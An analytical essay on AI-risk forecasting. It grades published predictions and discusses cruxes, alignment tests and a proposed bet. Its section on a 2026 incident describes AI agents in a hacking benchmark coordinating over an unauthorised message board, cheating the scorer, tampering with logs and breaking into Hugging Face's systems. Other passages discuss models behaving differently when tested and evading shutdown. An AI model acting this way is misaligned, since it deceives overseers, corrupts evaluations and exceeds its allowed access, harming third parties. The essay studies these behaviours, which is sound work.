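Faster software progress brings powerful AI closer, whichever man is right about takeoff. But it supports the case for an abrupt takeoff only if the gains keep growing once AI itself produces them.

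### World output and regulation

World output has so far stayed near its trend, as Yudkowsky expected. It grew by between 3% and 4% a year from 2022 to 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. It grew by about 6% in 2021, but that was a rebound from a fall in 2020, and no year has come near 10%.

This does not yet count against Christiano, who gave no date for the four-year doubling or for his other forecasts about the physical economy, such as robots that halve the human work in factories and warehouses, driverless trucks everywhere, and the disappearance of most brokers in shipping. But he said that a big gap between what AI looks able to do and what it does in the economy would suggest that the world works as Yudkowsky thinks. That gap widens each year that AI gets much better while economic growth stays ordinary.

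Yudkowsky was right that AI would have little effect on world output for years, but the evidence that regulation explains the gap is weak. Writing software rarely requires a permit, unlike selling a vaccine or building a house, yet the developers in METR's trial gained nothing from AI. At AI companies, a shortage of computing power limits what faster coding can achieve. Delays in learning to use a new tool could also produce the same flat graph.

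Growth is fastest in chips and data centres, the lightly regulated industries where Christiano and Cotra expected it to start. So far this growth comes mostly from people spending more money, whereas Yudkowsky's concession about chip production applied to a supply chain that used AI at every step.

### A reader's predictions for 2026

In the comments on the 2021 dialogue, another reader asked people in both camps for predictions they could check by about 2026. One person who leaned towards Christiano offered seven, called them conservative, and said getting fewer than five right would be very disappointing.

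The prediction about cars is the easiest to grade. The reader expected between 10% and 70% of American car trips to be autonomous or in self-driving mode. This was far too high, since Americans make billions of car trips a week and driverless taxis carry hundreds of thousands of paying passengers. The prediction about games was that AI would beat the best humans at nearly all of them and learn most from the screen in less than a day on one chip. No program appears to have done this.

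By contrast, the reader underestimated progress in language. The reader expected public chatbots to be about as competent as GPT-3, with better memory and steadier personalities. Today's models are far better than that. The reader also predicted that chatbots would regularly pass Turing tests, and later specified that this meant fooling a competent judge for at least 30 minutes. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes.

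Another prediction was that AI would do at least half of the work that programmers did in 2019. This seems true at Anthropic, but there is no agreed way to measure it elsewhere. Companies sell humanoid robots, as predicted, and few people have one at home. World output has stayed near its trend, also as predicted. The reader expected a reputable body to credit AI with at least 0.5% of world output, but the person who had asked for predictions pointed out that an accountancy firm had already credited it with $2 trillion in 2018, more than 2%. The last prediction was that at least two job titles would lose half their workers. This has not happened to drivers or cashiers, two of the reader's most likely candidates.

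A generous judge might count four of the seven predictions as correct. The list was too optimistic about cars and games and too pessimistic about language, so the overall score is little help in telling whether a reader would have expected AI too early or too late. The score also can't show whether Christiano or Yudkowsky forecast better, because Yudkowsky offered no comparable list.

### A pessimist who forecast in detail

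Daniel Kokotajlo has published the kind of forecasts that critics ask pessimists for. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, most of his 2021 year-by-year forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", came true. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both arrived in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda, which turned out to be small.

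In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, and that they had accepted some unlikely details to be specific.

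| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end of the year |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $55 billion | Reportedly near $70 billion by September |
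| Leading company's valuation, end of 2026 | $2.5 trillion | OpenAI was seeking about $1.4 trillion in September, according to Reuters |
| Speed-up of AI software research, end of 2026 | 1.9 times | Perhaps 1.6 times for engineering alone |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, they divided the actual pace of change by the predicted pace, and they concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. A note added in July gave a preliminary estimate of the pace nearer 75%, and in August AI Futures Project estimated it at 70% to 90%.

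At 65% speed, the time from the scenario's publication to the start of its takeoff grows from about 1.7 years to 2.7, so the takeoff would start in late 2027. The time from publication to superintelligence grows from 2.7 years to a little over four, which puts superintelligence in mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved this period later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

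This kind of self-grading is valuable because the authors fixed their numbers in advance and published every result in a spreadsheet, where anyone can dispute them. They also reported unflattering details, including an error in a graph they had released with the scenario. On METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can handle, progress ran at 1.04 times the speed of the trajectory they say their model implied, but only 0.66 times the speed of the one in the graph.

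But the authors still chose how to combine the results. Averaging over categories gives 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Those figures make their scenario look worse, so the choice was not self-serving, but an outsider could defend almost any number between 58% and 84%.

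In a discussion at Second Thoughts, the forecasters explained that the score for research speed-up was low mostly because METR's trial had changed their minds about how much AI was helping in early 2025. The rate of improvement since then was closer to what they had expected. Flaws in a test can also distort a score. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified (27.6% of the set) and found that at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole test, so a score of 85% was harder to reach than it looked.

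In a survey that AI Futures Project cites, other forecasters also predicted too high a score for 2025 on the same coding test (88%) and underestimated the combined revenue of AGI companies by about half. Both errors count slightly against Yudkowsky's picture, in which AI looks very clever but earns little until the end.

The 65% pace figure is mainly evidence about timelines. Even when a forecaster's median is right, events should run slower than it half the time, so the figure does not refute Kokotajlo's dates, and he and Lifland had already moved their dates later during 2025. The figure is little evidence about takeoff, because the scenario places that in 2027. It also does not show that Kokotajlo forecast better than the sceptics, who did not publish rival numbers for the same measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that Lifland and the founders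 of Mechanize disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores mean.

The scenario's claims about safety are the hardest to grade. It predicted that in 2025 no AI in ordinary use would, unprovoked, misbehave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo could not decide whether Grok's "MechaHitler" episode broke that prediction, because users had provoked some of it. The scenario also said that researchers would be unable to tell whether their models were deeply honest or had only learned to look honest. A reader who raised this in response to the grading observed that "aligned" remains a claim and not a measurement. Even if *AI 2027* proved exactly right about revenue, coding and computing power in every year up to its last, those results would therefore fit both the ending in which everyone dies and the one in which people survive.

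## Which observations could separate the camps before a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most systematic attempt to find near-term observations that bear on doom itself. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, it had worried and unworried forecasters work together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results a year later in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

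### Looking for cruxes that resolve by 2030

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

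All this effort barely changed either group's estimates. The median sceptic's probability of an AI-caused "existential catastrophe" by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's best arguments well.

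No participant in the project held the near-certain-doom view. The highest estimate in the concerned group was 65% at the start and 55% at the end, so the results reflect a disagreement between moderate pessimists and sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose participants because they disagreed, which means the two groups' medians are not typical of any profession.

Their definition of catastrophe is narrower than doom, covering only extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion or the population below one million for a million years. An AI that took permanent control and left a billion people alive would not count. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, commenting on the institute's announcement, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, said the focus on extinction might be misleading because he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely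 than extremely bad outcomes in general. But a broader definition narrows the gap only a little. On the question of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the camps' medians were 32% and 1%.

The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned the best 11 or so into precise questions, and each participant spent about ten minutes forecasting each one. Four questions received about an hour of work. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event in it was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened, and the organisers calculated how likely catastrophe would be if it did not.

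They scored each question by how much a participant should expect to learn from the answer. In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. On the project's logarithmic scale, learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average, while knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it.

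Each group's best question due by 2030 removed 2.4% of uncertainty for the median concerned participant and 1.2% for the median sceptic. If each person could pick their own best question, the medians were 5.3% and 9.5%, respectively.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens, if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
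| The computing power needed for a top benchmark score falls a hundredfold within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 23.1% | 0.3%, 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 17.8% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimates have halved | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
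| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not fit together as one person's would. The row on economic growth casts doubt on the usefulness of much of the betting described so far. Growth of 4% would not have changed the median member's view in either group, partly because that rate is not very unusual and partly because many participants saw no clear link between growth and danger. Most questions about AI's abilities also did poorly.

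The most informative question for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The question that scored best with the concerned group named five alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares. Rosenberg and colleagues think this probably reflects trust, since people whose judgement you respect would change their minds only if something important had happened. That is sensible, but these questions don't identify what would have to happen, and someone would still have to examine AI systems to find out.

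### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The question about METR did the most to bring the groups together, ranking first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, the sceptic, initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake gives a 15% chance that METR will find these abilities by the end of 2030, and Yael gives 31.5%.

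If METR does find them, Yael goes up to 30.5%, Blake hardly moves, and they end up about 30 points apart. If it doesn't, Yael goes down to 19.4% and they are about 19 apart. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts into a single 22% chance of the finding and calculate an expected gap of 21.48 points, which is 5.35% smaller than before. (The rounded figures given here come to about 21.7.)

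Even that convergence depends on combining the forecasts. Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, so Yael, who gives the alarming result a 31.5% chance, should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake thinks that result less likely and should expect the gap to shrink to about 20.9. The question scores well because Yael, who would be alarmed by the result, also thinks it more likely.

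The question about alignment researchers has the opposite effect. A concerned participant called Riley saw a 20% chance of good news on this question, which would have lowered Riley's estimate of catastrophe from 30% to 15%. A sceptic called Claire saw a 1% chance of it and put catastrophe at one in a billion either way. On a combined forecast, the good news probably won't come. Riley would then become slightly more worried, and the two would be further apart.

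Arithmetic also limits how much any near-term question can be expected to change someone's mind. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Likewise, a pessimist at 95% can't give more than a 10% chance to ever falling to 50%. So people with extreme views should rarely expect to change them much, and struggling to name a likely observation that would do so isn't a sign of bad faith.

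The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but gave those events only about a 0.2% chance. The concerned group's answers were less stable. Their median estimate of catastrophe if the events happened was 37% in the ten-minute version of the question and 17% in the one-hour version, where they gave 23% if the events didn't happen. The wording may have differed slightly between the versions, but participants could also have concluded on reflection that such deaths would force governments to act.

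The concerned group also disagreed about what the METR finding would mean, which makes it a poor test for separating the camps. One member thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Another thought it would be mildly reassuring, because it would show that evaluators could catch these abilities by 2030. A sceptic pointed out that AI might only barely have all three abilities, that having them is different from using them, and that the discovery would lead people to strengthen safeguards.

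Over longer periods the groups were much closer. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would lead to at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what happens after AI becomes very capable, and few questions that resolve by 2030 can test that.

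### Whether good forecasters are less afraid

If no single event separates the camps, observers could trust the extinction forecast of whichever camp forecasts better in general. The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a partial check. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

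By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute graded them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, shows that both groups had underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Bits to the experts |
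|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 |

The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was close to Christiano's 8%, and the superforecasters' was far lower. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about six bits, or odds of roughly 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that. It still favours the experts, who were more worried about extinction.

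That advantage disappears across all 38 questions, on which superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was, and far more machines to be removing carbon dioxide from the air. The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

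So neither optimists nor pessimists can claim that the best forecasters agree with them. But the test was fairly weak. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may also have little to do with judging what goals a superhuman AI would have. Accuracy on AI questions is more relevant, but the experts did better on those mainly because they expected progress sooner.

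Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favor the experts by about 3.2 bits, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 0.12 bits. Either answer would again be evidence about what AI can do.

### Observations about alignment

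One way to test the camps' views is to track how often AI models misbehave as they become more capable. Barnett and colleagues credit years of patching with making language models more controllable, so they should expect the rate to keep falling. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave models with strange drives, which more capable models have more ways to act on. They should expect new and more serious kinds of misbehaviour, at least until models learn to hide it.

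The result can easily depend on whether one measures the rate of misbehaviour or the total number of incidents. Suppose models misbehave in one task in 1,000 this year and one in 10,000 next year, while companies give them 100 times as many tasks. The rate falls by 90%, but the number of incidents rises tenfold. A sceptic would cite the rate, a pessimist would cite the total, and both figures would be correct. Both also depend on the length of the tasks, since longer tasks give a model more chances to do something wrong, and on which incidents companies decide to report.

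A better test is whether a fix holds in situations that the developer did not train for. This test bears most directly on the disagreement about whether training gives AI the goals its developers want. Suppose a company finds that its model cheats on 20% of coding tasks and trains it until the figure is 2%. The model also used to cheat on 20% of accounting tasks, which were not part of this training. If cheating there drops to 3%, the model seems to have learned something general about honesty. If it drops only to 17%, the model has learned not to cheat when writing code. Barnett and colleagues should expect a result like the first. Yudkowsky and Soares should give more weight to the second, because their comparison with evolution implies that what training rewards and what the AI comes to want diverge in new surroundings.

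This test fails if the developer sees the new situations in advance, since it can then train on them. The result also depends on how much those situations differ from the ones the fix was developed on, so someone has to decide on that difference before running the test. Nearly any fix will hold on a slightly reworded coding task but break down somewhere if a determined researcher looks long enough.

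Researchers can also check whether models behave better when a task looks like a test. They would give a model the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once disguised as ordinary work, and compare its behaviour. A growing difference would support the pessimists' warning about AI that behaves well until it is strong enough not to. Sceptics should expect a small difference, or one that training can remove.

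But if a model recognises the disguise, it behaves equally well both times, and the difference disappears only because the model knows it is being tested. A difference can also have innocent causes, just as people drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. Finding a difference is still more informative than finding none, and a pessimist has to say before the test how likely she thinks the model is to see through the disguise.

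The strongest evidence would be humans still being alive years after AI had taken over most work. If a pessimist gave this a 5% chance and a sceptic gave it 95%, survival would favour the sceptic by 19 to 1, or about 4.2 bits. Barnett has set up a prediction market on whether Yudkowsky would concede if humans survived wide automation. Traders can collect their winnings because the market concerns only futures in which people are alive. The same is true of a $10 bet that a commenter says he made with Yudkowsky in 2008, separate from Caplan's 2017 bet.

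The market is a weak test of Yudkowsky's theory, though it could embarrass him. A low price could mean that traders think he is stubborn or that he would have good reasons not to concede. If AI could do most jobs but still fell short of the superhuman AI his claim is about, he could say that nobody had built the dangerous system yet. For survival to count against his claim, he and Barnett would have to agree now on what the AI must be able to do and how many years people must then survive. Even then, the evidence would come too late to guide any decision about whether to automate.

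### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR then spent six days at OpenAI with Greenblatt, investigating what the agents had done and why. Cotra had helped Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet in 2021. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

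The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In his summary, Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 of them, each running in a separate environment, used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account of the report by the company noze, about 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

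Both camps had loosely described something like this in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks as evidence of alien drives. They can point out that the agents put enormous effort into something nobody wanted, and that they cooperated despite being isolated. Barnett and colleagues had called AI misbehaviour rare and much like human misbehaviour, and had predicted that people would notice faults in systems too weak to conquer the world. They can answer that the agents wanted a better score, that people did notice, and that investigators were explaining the incident within weeks.

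A reader in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quoted a case in which an agent judged that another agent's actions were malicious and decided not to take part. A sceptic could treat this as a sign that safety training works. A pessimist could reply that one refusal means little when hundreds of others joined in.

On balance, the incident seems to be some evidence against the sceptics, because coordinated deception on this scale is more surprising if training gives developers close control over what AI does. It is much weaker evidence for near-certain doom, because many people who expect AI to stay under control also expect it to exploit badly designed tests, and researchers had described programs doing so since the 1990s.

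Nobody can quantify this, because neither camp appears to have registered odds on anything like the break-in, and anyone who gives a probability now already knows what happened. The closest earlier forecasts were on the institute's question about METR, where sceptics gave a 1% chance of a yes and the concerned group gave 25%. A yes would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, or 4.6 bits.

The break-in doesn't settle that question. For that, METR or a similar group would have to conclude that AI can work out how to replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test environment, while Wijk and colleagues were reconstructing one incident. The question about disabling a costly system after it seeks power is no easier to apply, because a judge would first have to decide whether breaking into a company to understand a scorer counts as seeking power. A dramatic event can therefore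 provide several bits of evidence or none, depending on how people worded a question three years earlier.

The incident also shows how much a test depends on access to reliable records. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A reader in the same online discussion objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the American agency that investigates air crashes. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A bet that relies on an agent's record of its own actions could pay the wrong side.

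METR has since proposed that a full investigation should establish whether the behaviour came from particular training runs that reinforced it, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the causes (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Answers to these questions would separate the camps much better than the incident did. If training had rewarded the agents for fooling a scorer, Barnett and colleagues should expect a corrected reward to solve the problem widely, while Yudkowsky and Soares should expect a similar problem to return in a different form.

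### Wordings that fail

Two people who wanted to bet on that difference would find that most of the obvious wordings don't work.

| Proposed claim | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "AI will be better aligned in 2028 than in 2027" | Nobody has said how to measure it, so each side can cite its own favourite behaviour |
| "AI companies will report fewer serious incidents" | A company can make this true by reporting less, and growing use can make it false while models improve |
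| "Researchers will get a leading model to deceive someone" | One success among thousands of attempts is enough, so both sides would say yes |
| "An AI will try to take over" | The judge has to decide what the AI intended |
| "METR will find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown" | This tests ability; a sceptic may expect AI to have the ability and never use it |
| "Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong" | This tests Yudkowsky |
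| "Humans will be alive in 2035" | A pessimist who wins cannot collect, and survival proves little if nobody has built superhuman AI |

A prediction can also be worded too strictly. "No leading model will ever cheat" is clear, but a single case would disprove it, so a sceptic who expects gradual improvement would never bet on it. The prediction has to be about a rate, with a threshold between the rates the two sides expect.

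### A complete bet

The following terms are an illustration, and nobody has agreed to them. They test whether fixes carry over to new situations. They use only models that anyone can buy access to, so the result doesn't depend on a company's cooperation.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Between the two test dates, misbehaviour falls at least half as much on the hidden tasks as on the public ones, measured as a percentage of where each started |
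| Models | The most capable general model that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each offer to the public on each date; the rates are averages over the three |
| Misbehaviour | The model reports success after cheating, or does something that its written instructions forbid |
| Public tasks | 1,000 coding tasks, which the judge publishes after the first test |
| Hidden tasks | 2,000 tasks from law, accounting and office administration; a random half for each date |
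| Dates | Tests in January 2027 and January 2028; ruling by 1 April 2028 |
| Judge | An outside evaluator that both sides accept, such as METR; for disputes, a panel with one member from each side and a third whom those two choose |
| Void if | The public rate starts below 10% or falls by less than half, or the hidden rate starts below 10% |

Suppose the models misbehave on 20% of both the public and the hidden tasks in 2027. A year later they misbehave on 4% of the public tasks, a fall of 80%. The claim is then true if misbehaviour on the hidden tasks has fallen by at least 40%, to 12% or less. With 1,000 tasks, chance should rarely move one model's rate by more than about 2.5 percentage points, so only a result close to the threshold would be in doubt.

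Publishing the coding tasks invites the companies to train on them, and the hidden tasks can then measure how far the resulting fix extends beyond the published ones. The hidden tasks need two halves because the companies could record anything the judge sends to their models in 2027. The judge checks the models' actual work and uses what they say about it only to see whether they claim success. The void clause excludes a result that would count against the sceptics, a failure to reduce misbehaviour even on published tasks, but without it a tiny change in a tiny number could decide the claim.

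The hidden tasks should look like ordinary requests, but a cunning enough model might still recognise them. The pessimist has to allow for this in her odds before she agrees to the bet. Suppose she gives the claim 40%, with 25% for fixes that really carry over and 15% for models that pass because they recognise the test. A sceptic who trusts the current methods might say 80%, and a gradualist such as Christiano might say 65%. These figures are guesses about what each view implies.

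| Pair | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic (80%) and pessimist (40%) | Sceptic wins 1 bit | Pessimist wins 1.6 bits |
| Sceptic (80%) and gradualist (65%) | Sceptic wins 0.3 bits | Gradualist wins 0.8 bits |
| Gradualist (65%) and pessimist (40%) | Gradualist wins 0.7 bits | Pessimist wins 0.8 bits |

If the sceptic's 80% is correct, his expected gain over the pessimist is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.58, or about 0.48 bits. If the pessimist's 40% is correct, her expected gain over him is 0.6 × 1.58 − 0.4 × 1, or about 0.55 bits. Each gain is roughly ten times what Christiano and Yudkowsky could expect from the Olympiad bet. If they bet money, the sceptic could stake $60 against her $40, and each would expect to gain $20. The bet would pay out soon enough for most pessimists to use the money, and one who expects to die before April 2028 could ask the sceptic to pay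 first.

Suppose an observer accepted these odds and began at 9 to 1 in favour of the pessimist's view over the sceptic's, a probability of 90%. She would move to 4.5 to 1 (about 82%) if the claim proved true and 27 to 1 (about 96%) if it proved false.

Yudkowsky might object that good results from weak models are not evidence about superhuman ones. He would then have to give the claim a probability of about 80% too, so he and the sceptic would have nothing to bet on. He also could not cite a failed fix in 2028 as support for his view.
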